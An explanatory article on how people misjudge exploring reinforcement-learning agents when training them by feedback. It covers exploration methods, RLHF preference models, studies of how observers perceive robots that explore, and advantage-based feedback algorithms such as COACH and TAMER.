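# How People Misjudge Exploring Agents When Training Them by Feedback

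## What is exploration, and when does feedback on it mislead?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It takes an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its later choices to get higher scores. For many tasks nobody can write a rule that produces the right scores, so a person judges the agent's behaviour instead. But an agent can find out what an action leads to only by trying it, so part of its behaviour during training consists of trials, and the person judging it often cannot tell a trial from a mistake.

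### Agents, policies and exploration

A delivery robot in an office building carries parcels from the post room to the far wing, which it can reach by either of two corridors. It has driven corridor A hundreds of times and corridor B only once, slowly. One afternoon it enters corridor B, moves forward a metre, stops, turns around and goes back to A. Someone sees this and has to rate how good the behaviour was.

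At every moment the robot is in some state (its position, its sensor readings) and picks an action, such as driving on or turning round. Its policy is the rule by which it picks. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a policy as a mapping from each state to a set of probabilities over the available actions. A policy that always does the same thing in the same place is just the special case in which one action has probability 1. The return of a run is the sum of the rewards along it:

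$$R=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. If the robot earns 10 for a parcel and loses 1 for every ten seconds on the way, then with $\gamma=1$ a forty-second trip has a return of 6. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

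The robot uses its past trips to estimate the return that each action leads to. The action with the highest estimate is the greedy action, and saying that an agent "believes" an action is best means only that the action has the highest estimate. Suppose the estimate is 6 for A and 4 for B. A robot that always took the greedy action would always drive down A, so its estimate for B would never change, even if B were really worth 8. Exploration lets the robot correct such errors. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes it as sometimes selecting an action other than the one that currently looks best, in order to improve the estimates.

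The simplest method is epsilon-greedy choice. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as picking a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and two corridors, half of the random picks are B, so the robot enters B on about five trips in a hundred. The rule also explains why the robot turns back. Suppose it chooses at every metre whether to go on or turn back. One metre into B, the greedy action is still to return to A, and the robot takes it with probability 0.95. The chance that it starts down B and keeps going for four metres is about six in a million. The robot will therefore look hesitant in B, although nothing in its program corresponds to hesitation.

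Other agents have no separate random mode. They draw every action from the policy, and the policy itself leaves some probability on actions that look worse. One way to set those probabilities, also in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, is the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/T}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return of action $a$ in state $s$, and the temperature $T$ controls how evenly the probability is spread across actions. With estimates of 6 and 4, the robot enters B on about 12% of trips at a temperature of 1, 27% at 2, and fewer than 2% at 0.5. The robot will often try a corridor that looks slightly worse and hardly ever one that looks terrible, whereas the random picks in epsilon-greedy are equally likely to be either. Under both rules, the programmer can reduce exploration or turn it off after training.

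### Two ways of training on human judgement

Training the robot in the ordinary way would require someone to decide in advance how many seconds of delay are as bad as startling one colleague. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) remarks that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the task itself, and that when the standard is a matter of taste, there may be no single true reward. One of the paper's running examples is a household robot that must learn where its new owners want their things.

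The direct remedy is evaluative feedback, in which a human trainer watches the agent live and sends a signal that rates how good or bad an action was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), this signal replaces the reward from the environment. Researchers have interpreted the signal in several ways. Some treat it as a reward. Zhang and colleagues describe one such system, by Pilarski and co-workers, that counted approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had the agent fit a model to the trainer's signals and take the action with the highest predicted score. In Tetris, the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game. A later interpretation treats the signal as the action's advantage,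 meaning how much better the action was than the average result of the agent's current policy.

Under the Knox and Stone method, a trainer who presses the disapproval button as the robot starts to enter B lowers the predicted score of entering B, and the robot will keep to A until something raises that score again. Feedback also arrives late. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual lag between an event and the trainer's response at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a signal arrived roughly 6 to 24 decisions late. A press meant for the turn into B could be credited to the turn back out, so their algorithm assigns feedback to actions a set number of steps earlier.

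Live feedback also occupies a person for as long as the agent trains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by using recorded clips. The system showed a person, the labeller, pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The labeller marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declared the pair impossible to compare. From these preference comparisons the system fitted a reward model, a function that assigns a reward to each observation and action, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards. These steps ran at the same time, so new behaviour kept producing new clips. The labellers were mostly contractors given a task description of a sentence or two. They took three to five seconds over an average pair, and the agent needed their judgement on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

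This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues use the term for any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, so it can include scalar ratings as well as comparisons.

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Christiano and colleagues used this one, for clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ and a learned reward $\hat r$:

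$$P(\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The left side is the probability that the labeller prefers the first clip. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If the model gives a total of 2 to a clip of steady driving in A and −1 to a clip of the robot turning round in B, the probability of a preference for A is about 95%. Equal totals give 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the reward function that makes the labellers' choices most probable. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, Christiano and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that the answer is random, which lowers the 95% to about 91%.

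Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this the partial-return model, because it counts only the return within the clip. They object that it ignores how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip, and that it can favour a bad decision with a lucky outcome, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. One of their illustrations compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward, because the scrape lowers the reward of the second and the crash in the first has not happened yet.

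They propose modelling preferences by regret instead. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) distinguishes the outcomes that yield reward within a clip from regret, the clip's distance from optimal behaviour. Regret handles the two cars properly, but Knox and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes people recognise a good decision when they see one, which is less likely where they lack expertise. This assumption matters a good deal for exploration, because a labeller who has never walked down corridor B lacks that expertise.

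### When a low rating is right, and when it misleads

A low rating for exploration can still be correct. If corridor B ends at a locked fire door, entering it is a bad way to deliver a parcel, and a trainer who rates it low helps the robot. A reward model needs such examples, because if every clip in the data shows corridor A, the model can assign any reward to B and fit the data equally well.

Christiano and colleagues always drew their first comparisons from an untrained policy, so the early clips showed plenty of poor behaviour. In one set of runs, they collected comparisons only at the start, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score, which led to endless volleys. Human error played no part, because the labels were simulated from the game's own score. The reward model lacked judgements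 of behaviour that the agent arrived at later. Feedback has to continue during training so that someone can see each new kind of bad behaviour and mark it down.

People can also give clumsy attempts fair credit. In the racing game Enduro, random exploration seldom gets the agent past another car, so an agent that learned from the game score struggled. Human labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking, and the agent they trained did better.

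Feedback misleads when the rating rests on a false belief. A person watching an agent sees its movements and has to infer the reasons for them. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with nine people who watched a simulated agent learn to cross a frozen lake. One inference was that the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety. Someone rating the robot in corridor B can go wrong through a false belief about what the robot normally does, what corridor B is worth, or what the robot will do after training.

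The robot takes A on 95 trips in 100, but a trainer who happens to see it turn into B cannot look up that figure. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers have to estimate the policy from the actions they observe, and found that this estimate affects whether people reward or punish the same action. The estimate is poor when the sample is small. Someone who watches five deliveries has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one trip into B, and a person who saw one in five would put the rate at 20%, four times too high. That trainer may punish the robot harshly to break a habit it does not have. Conversely, a trainer who thinks the robot usually blunders into the loading bay will praise a trip into B as progress, and if A is the better corridor, the praise teaches the robot to take A less often. Trainers can make both mistakes even if they know exactly how good each corridor is.

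Now let the labeller know the robot's habits perfectly but not the building. Corridor B is a short cut. The clip stops while the robot is standing still, one metre in. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) offers a way to write down what happens next: a person prefers the clip with the higher sum of rewards inside it plus the value of the state in which it ends,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

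where $V(s_T)$ stands for what the person expects to follow. Put some numbers in. The clip of A contains a reward of 1 and ends in a place worth 5, for a total of 6. The clip of B contains nothing and ends in a place worth 8. B should win. But the labeller takes B for a dead end, values it at 1, and picks A. The partial-return formula has no term for where a clip ends, so the fitting procedure can account for the choice only by giving lower rewards to what happened in the clip, which here means driving into B. A false belief about the far end of the corridor has become a penalty on its first metre. How often labellers make this kind of error is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues suspect something close to it in the game Qbert, where their agent failed to get past the first level on human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. They did not test the explanation.

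The last false belief is about how the robot will behave after training. Suppose corridor B runs past an open stairwell, and the robot weaves as it goes by. The labeller knows that B is shorter and that the robot normally takes A, but expects the finished robot to weave in the same way and eventually fall down the stairs. So the labeller prefers A. But if the weaving came from random picks, and the programmer sets $\epsilon$ to zero when training ends, the finished robot would have driven past the stairwell in a straight line. The label has then steered the robot away from the better corridor because of a danger that would have ended with training.

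Labellers can also do damage by overestimating what an agent will be able to do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long one well away from it. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly, so a labeller who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. If the trained car is still somewhat clumsy, it may then go over the edge. This is a thought experiment, but it supports their wider proposal that people's preferences depend on what they believe the agent will be capable of, which they build into a belief-based preference model. A labeller therefore cannot safely assume that all of an agent's flaws will disappear after training, or that all of them will persist. In a two-second clip, weaving caused by $\epsilon$, which will stop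 when training does, may look exactly like weaving caused by a worn wheel bearing, which will continue.

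## What do people think is happening when they watch an agent explore?

In two studies, Hilpert and colleagues showed people an exploring agent and asked what they believed about it. They began with the nine interviews about the frozen lake, a small grid of ice squares with holes that the agent had to avoid on its way to the exit. They sorted the interviewees' remarks into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it makes decisions and how it learns. They then built a questionnaire around these themes, registered their plan in advance, and gave the questionnaire to 34 other people online.

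Nobody in either study could influence the agent. Earlier studies had mostly inferred people's beliefs from their feedback, but people who have just given feedback expect the agent to react, which affects how they see its next actions. Removing the option to give feedback avoids that problem, but it also means these studies can show only what people believe about exploration, not how they would rate it.

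The 34 participants watched two simulated robots. A cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight grid had to reach two patches of dirt and leave by an exit without breaking vases. It kept a table with one estimated return for every action in every state, and corrected an entry each time it acted. A robot arm had to push a box of medicine across a table to where a patient could reach it. Its movements varied continuously, so no table could list them all. It used neural networks to choose movements and estimate their value.

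Each video showed policies saved at regular intervals during training. The cleaning robot's video lasted 94 seconds and used policies saved every 500 episodes (attempts at the task) out of 10,000. The arm's video lasted 192 seconds and used policies saved every 1,000 steps out of 100,000. The researchers cut each video into early, middle and late clips of equal length, so a viewer saw about half a minute of the cleaning robot, or a minute of the arm, before answering.

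### Trial and error, or nothing at all

The questionnaire produced 816 answers, which is 34 people times six clips times four themes. The researchers split these into 1,105 separate statements and sorted the statements under each theme into four categories, leaving about 40 that they could not place. Several of the categories bear on exploration:

| Theme | Answers that make sense of exploration | Answers that see nothing there |
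|---|---|---|
| Goals | Learning about the environment: "Map the area out in more detail" | Lack of goals: no sign that the robot has a goal in mind |
| Knowledge | Knowledge about the environment: the layout of the room, what counts as furniture | Lack of knowledge: the robot does not know enough yet |
| Decision making | Undirected decisions: random moves, discovery, trial and error | Absence of decisions: the robot is not deciding anything |
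| Learning mechanisms | Learning by exploring: "It learns through trial and error" | Absence of learning: "I see no evidence of learning here" |

Some viewers described exploration about as well as a textbook would, without using technical vocabulary. Viewers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases. Others watched the same clips and denied that the robot was learning, although the introduction had told all of them that they were about to watch a robot learn. A colleague who passes the delivery robot in corridor B has not been told that it is learning.

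The paper charts how often each category came up in each phase of training, but its text gives no percentages, so it is harder to say how many people held each view. The underlying answers are public, so a recount could separate views that the published categories combine. For example, "undirected decisions" covers both the viewer who thought the robot moved mostly at random and the viewer who thought it was learning by discovery, though the two might well give different feedback.

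Asking about a robot's goals also invites people to name one. Some participants said it had none, but others may have thought so and named a goal to be polite. One investigator did the main coding, and the researchers list checking agreement between coders as future work. Three quarters of the participants were men. The categories are good evidence that people hold each of these beliefs, but they don't reliably show how common each one is.

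Some viewers overestimated the cleaning robot. They thought it was systematically working out the shape of the room or remembering where the vases stood. One thought it had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them from right to left. The robot had a table of estimated returns and no map of the room. A viewer who thinks the robot is surveying the room will mistake a random step for part of the survey, and may be puzzled when the robot later walks into a vase it had supposedly mapped.

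Viewers' ratings of how much the robot was learning rose from clip to clip in both tasks. They judged the cleaning robot to be learning faster than the arm early on and slower later, and the agents' actual learning curves crossed in the same way. By the last clips, viewers almost never described the robot as lacking knowledge or trying to learn about its surroundings.

These ratings show that people can tell when a robot is getting better at its job, which seems encouraging for training by feedback. But the researchers measured actual progress by the rewards that the agents collected, and those rewards came from visible events, such as dirt disappearing or a box reaching its target. The ratings therefore do not show that people can detect learning that has not yet changed what the robot does, and exploration produces a good deal of that kind of learning. Each rating also covered half a minute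 or more of behaviour, whereas a live trainer judges single actions and a labeller may see only a second or two.

### Three patterns of misjudgement

In *Grounding Insight*, a second analysis of the same answers, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) looked for mistakes that would matter to a teacher and identified three patterns.

People misread exploration in three ways. First, some people mistake it for randomness, a lack of goals, or a failure to learn. One comment was "It didn't learn anything," and another was that the robot seemed to decide at random. Second, some people accept that the robot learns but overlook gradual gains and underestimate how long learning takes. One viewer thought the robot had clearly gained knowledge over its attempts, then lost it when it made another error. Third, some people believe the robot has its priorities wrong. One viewer decided that avoiding furniture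 was plainly a main goal, then saw the robot get stuck wherever furniture stood in the way.

The mistake about time is easiest to understand by following the numbers in the robot's table. When the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it makes this correction:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Hilpert and colleagues rebuilt the cleaning task in simulation with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.95$. In a simpler, hypothetical version without the dirt and the vases, every estimate starts at zero, the exit gives a reward of 1, and the robot reaches it by chance along the same ten-step route each time.

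When the robot first arrives, only the last step of the route gains any value, and the estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.1. On the second arrival that estimate rises to 0.19, and the step before it gets its first value, 0.0095. Value spreads back towards the start by one step per arrival. The estimate for the first step stays at zero until the tenth arrival, so through the first nine the robot is no more likely than before to set off in the right direction. Someone who watches it leave the starting square on the ninth attempt sees it blunder about just as it did on the first, even though most of the route has already acquired some value.

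The simulation of the full task showed a similar lag. The robot's estimates went through large corrections in roughly the first 2,400 steps, before the reward it collected visibly rose. (The paper mainly proposes turning the size of these corrections into a signal that teachers can see.) A viewer who says during this period that the robot's behaviour isn't improving is right, but would be wrong to conclude that it has learned nothing.

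That distinction makes some of the paper's examples less clear-cut than their labels suggest. An epsilon-greedy agent chooses a share of its actions at random, so a viewer who says that the robot decides at random may be describing it correctly. Another viewer said that an accidental movement had reached the goal, which is how an agent with no useful estimates usually gets there for the first time. The paper also lists, under mistaken priorities, a remark that the robot was "just kinda doing stuff until something works", which is a good lay description of trial and error.

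Such remarks are misjudgements only if the participant also believes that a robot acting randomly cannot be learning or will never make progress. Some participants plainly believed this, but other quotations are too short to tell. The paper says that observers "often" make these mistakes but gives no count for any of the three patterns. The researchers were also looking for a misunderstanding that their proposed signal could correct, so they had a reason to collect errors but not accurate readings.

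The videos may have made the problem look smaller than it is. Because the footage skipped from one saved policy to the next, hundreds of training episodes could separate two consecutive attempts on screen. A trainer working live would have to watch all of them. If people miss gradual improvement when half a minute of video covers a third of the training run, they will probably miss more of it at full length, though a patient trainer might also notice patterns that half a minute cannot show.

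### When would people step in?

After each clip, the questionnaire also asked participants how they would help the robot learn the task better if they could. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analyses the 204 replies. Its scheme, TOSS, is named after the four things it finds in them: triggers that prompt a person to act, objectives they want the robot to reach, signals they would send, and overall strategies.

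According to the paper, people judged the robot's behaviour on three scales: whether it was a steady pattern or a one-off, whether to measure it against the robot's own past or the demands of the task, and whether it was what they wanted. Exploration can fall almost anywhere on these scales. One viewer saw a steady pattern that failed by the standard of the task, complaining that the robot seemed to wander "aimlessly" until it stumbled into dirt. Another saw an occasional glitch, in which the arm moved dramatically sideways. Someone else found the movements "too erratic". A viewer who said that the robot's aim had improved a lot was comparing it with its earlier performance, and was pleased even though the behaviour still fell short.

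Several of the fixes participants proposed would have removed the exploration along with the fault. One participant wanted to slow the arm down and perhaps take away its sideways movements, so that it could only move back and forth. Another wanted the cleaning robot to avoid squares it had already visited. An agent that never returns to a square cannot try a second action there, so it would have to judge the square by its first visit alone.

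Other replies show how their writers thought the robots worked. One wrote "Give it a goal", and another said that somebody needed to program the robot "to learn from its mistakes". The robots already had goals, in the form of rewards, and all they had been doing was learning from their mistakes. These replies are better evidence of a real misunderstanding than a remark about randomness alone, because the writers propose adding something the robot already has. They also show that the misunderstanding need not lead to punishment, since people who thought the robot lacked a goal wanted to give it one.

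The paper argues that people usually take aimless wandering as a sign that the robot has no direction, so they would give it information or show it what to do. They would keep evaluative feedback and small corrections for a robot that is roughly on course but imprecise. This connection is an interpretation of the replies, and the paper does not report how often it held. If this interpretation is right, people who want to give information to a wandering robot that learns only from approval and disapproval would have to approve, disapprove or do nothing. The study does not show which they would choose.

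Some participants would have deliberately left the robot to explore and learn by itself, which the paper calls a laissez-faire strategy and treats as a teaching decision. This is the response that an exploring agent most needs, but people chose it for different reasons. One seems to have felt that the robot ought to know the task by now, and another admitted to having run out of ideas. Neither reason shows much understanding of exploration. The question was how they would help, which must have nudged people towards helping, so the replies probably understate how many would have left a live robot alone.

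All of this comes from the same 34 people watching the same six clips, so the answers about the robot's learning and those about teaching it are not independent evidence that people misread exploration. One investigator again did the main coding, but this time senior researchers spent 30 hours reviewing it, and 26 people at a workshop checked the finished scheme.

### Curious robots with a job to do

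Independent evidence has to come from research on how people see curious robots, where the robot usually explores on purpose. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, ran three online video studies with 264 participants in total. In the videos, a person at a table asks a small wheeled robot to check the contents of one of eight numbered boxes. In the control video, the robot does this and reports back. In the others, it also goes to look at something nobody asked about.

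The researchers took this behaviour from a simple model of curiosity. The robot earns a task reward for delivering the answer, loses a little reward for every step, and earns an intrinsic reward for looking into any box whose contents it doesn't know. When the task reward is far larger than the other two, the robot goes straight to the requested box. As the intrinsic reward approaches the task reward, the robot starts to make detours, and when the intrinsic reward is larger, it inspects every box before it answers. The researchers then staged and filmed detours like these.

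Viewers rated each robot's curiosity and competence on five-point scales. In the first study, with 72 people, the results were these:

| What the robot did | Curiosity | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Checked only the requested box | 3.10 | 4.30 |
| Then checked a nearby box too | 3.76 | 3.67 |
| Then checked a distant box too | 3.59 | 3.46 |
| Checked a nearby box first | 3.64 | 3.60 |

Every detour made the robot look more curious and less competent. The differences among the three detours were too small to be reliable. Competence ratings dropped by 0.63 points for the nearby box, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and Walker and colleagues found similar or larger drops in both of their later studies.

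Taken together, the two columns show that viewers on average recognised that the robot was exploring but still marked it down. The interviews and questionnaires, by contrast, might suggest that trainers would rate exploration fairly if they recognised it. In a pilot with 48 people, the researchers had found that ratings of curiosity and competence were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 between the two underlying factors.

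Part of the penalty was fair. The user wanted to know about one box, and many viewers correctly complained that the detour took time and made the robot less efficient. Other comments reflected false beliefs about the robot. Some viewers took the detour for a malfunction, and one of them no longer knew whether the robot was reporting on the right box. Others said it was distracted. The average ratings combine all these responses, so we can't use them to work out how much of the drop came from misreading the robot's behavior.

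In one video from the second study, which had another 72 participants, the extra box turned out to be the one the user wanted next. Participants rated the robot's competence at 3.79, compared with 3.56 for the same detour when the user did not want that box next and 4.27 for no detour. This suggests that people gave the robot some credit once they could see a use for what it had learned, but not enough to make up for the detour. Some suspected a coincidence and were unsure whether it deserved any credit. Most exploration during training has no such visible use. In the third study, a robot that explained its detour as useful also regained only part of the lost ratings.

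People also need visible cues to recognise exploration. In another video from the second study, the robot inspected a wastebasket. The researchers expected this to seem especially curious, since a wastebasket has nothing to do with counting boxes. Viewers rated it less curious than checking a box, at 3.54 against 3.97, and only 13 of the 72 mentioned the wastebasket when they described the video. Many may not have realised that the robot was inspecting anything. The detour to a box came with a purposeful tilt of the head and a beep. A random step in a grid or a twitch of a robot arm has no such cues, which may help explain why viewers of the cleaning robot and the arm disagreed so widely about what they were seeing.

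Live contact with an exploring robot can leave a better impression. In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2020) had 24 people interact with a ball-shaped robot in two modes. In one mode the robot reacted to its surroundings by fixed rules. In the other it kept adapting so as to raise its predictive information, meaning the amount that its past sensor readings reveal about its future ones:

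$$I(\text{past};\text{future})=H(\text{future})-H(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied or uncertain something is. The robot scores well if its future readings are varied (the first term is large) yet predictable from what came before (the second is small). It scores poorly if it sits still, because its readings don't vary, or if it jerks about at random, because they can't be predicted. The resulting exploration looks more like play than like epsilon-greedy's occasional random picks.

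Participants rated the adapting robot as significantly warmer, which covers friendliness and trustworthiness, and rated the two modes as similarly competent. With 24 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in competence. Scheunemann and colleagues had also designed the session to keep competence from being a factor. They didn't tell participants what the robot was for or let them give it orders. Participants could only play with it and try to work out how it behaved.

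That is the most likely reason why exploration did not lower this robot's ratings but lowered the box-checking robot's by more than half a point, although the two studies also differ in the robot, the kind of exploration, and whether people met the machine or watched a video. This robot had no job to neglect, but anyone who trains an agent by feedback has a job in mind for it and sees each trial as time taken from that job.

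## Does feedback on an action depend on what the agent did before?

The same step can look like progress or a lapse, depending on what the agent did before. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether this changes the feedback people give. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square on a grid as fast as possible without crossing any green ones.

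Each participant learned at the start that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour left, then up, then across to the goal. A good dog took the shortest route that avoided the green. After every step, the participant set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers scored these responses from −50 to 50, with 0 for doing nothing.

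Training lasted three episodes, and the dog followed a script whatever feedback it received. In the first two episodes it behaved as its label said. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all the participants rated an identical first step and only the dog's history differed:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
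| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

(The published conference paper has the same numbers as the earlier preprint, but calls the conditions improving, steady and degrading.)

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The bad dog's ratings differed reliably from each of the other dogs' ratings, but the alright dog's and the good dog's ratings did not differ reliably. The good dog's average rating was slightly milder than the alright dog's, even though the good dog was the only one whose behaviour had got worse. If people simply compared a step with the dog's usual standard, they should have rated the good dog most harshly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people reward improvement, but little evidence that they punish decline.

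The study is also limited because participants knew the dog's label before they started, so they did not have to work out its habits from its behaviour, as they would with a real agent. Responses varied widely within every group, and the paper does not give the number of participants. Still, tiredness cannot explain why the same step was praised in one group and punished in another. It could explain what earlier researchers had mostly noticed, that trainers give less feedback as training goes on.

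### Measuring an action against a habit

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed the advantage as a model of this kind of feedback:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s),\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. The baseline, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the average of these returns over the actions the agent might take in $s$, weighted by how likely it is to take each one.

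Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction where it can turn into the loading bay (worth 0), corridor A (worth 5), or corridor B (worth 10). If it nearly always turns into the loading bay, the baseline is about 0, so turning into A earns +5. If it nearly always turns into B, the baseline is about 10, so turning into A earns −5.

Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in a similar way. They reward a clumsy attempt while it is still an improvement and punish it once the animal can do better. They also reduce the rewards for a good action as the animal adopts it. Likewise, the advantage of B falls to zero as the robot comes to take B every time.

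If the robot explores with an epsilon-greedy policy around B, with $\epsilon=0.3$, it takes B with probability 0.8 and each of the other turns with probability 0.1. The baseline is then $0.8\times10+0.1\times5+0.1\times0=8.5$, so turning into A earns −3.5 and turning into B earns +1.5. Because exploration lowers the baseline, the trainer should criticize A a little less than if the robot always took B, and should keep giving B some praise.

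If a trainer mistakes a few random turns into the loading bay for a habit, they set the baseline at 0. The next time the agent tries A, it then receives +5 when it should receive −3.5.

A trainer can also know the robot's habits exactly but misjudge how much a corridor is worth. Suppose the robot usually takes A, with probability 0.8, and tries B and the loading bay with probability 0.1 each. The true baseline is 5, so the correct feedback for B is +5. But the trainer has never walked down B and thinks it is worth only 2. The trainer's baseline is then $0.8\times5+0.1\times2=4.2$, and the trainer gives B feedback of −2.2.

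| Situation | Loading bay | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot usually takes B; accurate trainer | −8.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Same robot; trainer thinks it usually takes the loading bay | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Robot usually takes A; accurate trainer | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Same robot; trainer thinks B is worth 2 | −4.2 | +0.8 | −2.2 |

The mistake about the robot's habit adds 8.5 to every rating, so the gaps between the actions stay the same, but the mistake about B puts the best action below A.

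*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still cites MacGlashan and colleagues for the view that trainers' feedback is closer to an advantage than to a reward. Their one experiment is weak support for this view, since the harshest ratings did not go to the dog that the view predicts.

### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for this kind of feedback. In an ordinary actor-critic agent, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse things went than expected. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

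The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. At the junction, these could be one preference for each turn, which the Boltzmann rule converts into probabilities. The robot draws a turn from its policy, the trainer responds with feedback $f$, and COACH changes the preferences by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)\,\frac{f}{\pi(s,a)}$$

Moving $\theta$ along the gradient $\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)$ makes the chosen turn more likely. Positive feedback moves $\theta$ in this direction, and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Stronger feedback or a higher learning rate $\alpha$ makes the move larger. Turns the robot takes more often would otherwise get more updates, and dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ corrects for this.

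If the robot that usually chooses B has a learning rate of 0.05 and tries A, the correct feedback of −3.5 lowers its probability of choosing A from 10% to about 7.7%. The mistaken feedback of +5 raises it to about 14.3%, so a single misjudged trial moves the policy in the wrong direction.

Over many visits, though, this particular mistake cancels out. MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

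$$\mathbb{E}[f]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-v(s)$$

where $v(s)$ can be any quantity that does not depend on the action taken. The advantage is the case where $v(s)$ is the true baseline. The trainer who thinks the robot usually blunders into the loading bay is using $v(s)=0$, which the condition also allows. That trainer gives A too much praise, but gives B +10, and the robot takes B eight times as often. Each reward for B lowers the preference for A a little. On average the preference for A changes by $0.1\times(-3.5)\,\alpha$ per visit, exactly as it would with an accurate trainer. The mistake makes learning noisier, which could matter in a short training session, but it does not change where learning is heading.

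This only works if the trainer rates the routine trips by the same standard as the unusual ones. COACH does not require feedback at every step and treats missing feedback as 0. A trainer who gives +5 for the surprising trip into A and no feedback for the ordinary trips into B will gradually teach the robot to prefer A.

If the trainer undervalues B, no baseline can correct the feedback. The error is in $Q$, so it differs from action to action and does not cancel. COACH will reliably converge on corridor A, because A is the best action according to the feedback.

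To give exact advantage feedback, a trainer would also have to "peer inside" the agent, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. A trainer who can only estimate the agent's policy has to keep revising the estimate as the agent learns. MacGlashan and colleagues left the gap between the policy and the trainer's estimate for future work. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) remarks that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

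### When praise makes an agent unlearn

In TAMER, a method by Knox and Stone, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted score. Zhang and colleagues explain that TAMER treats feedback as the value of an action under a fixed ideal policy that the trainer has in mind. The rating is therefore not supposed to depend on what the agent usually does.

That causes problems even when the trainer is accurate. While the robot still enters the loading bay by mistake, A earns +5 and B earns +10. Once it has learned to take B, each further trip there earns only +1.5, and B's predicted score falls towards +1.5. The robot now seldom visits A, so A's score stays near +5. Eventually B's score drops below A's, and the robot goes back to A, the worse corridor. The trainer will then punish it for taking A and it will learn to take B again, but to an observer it seems to have forgotten what it learned.

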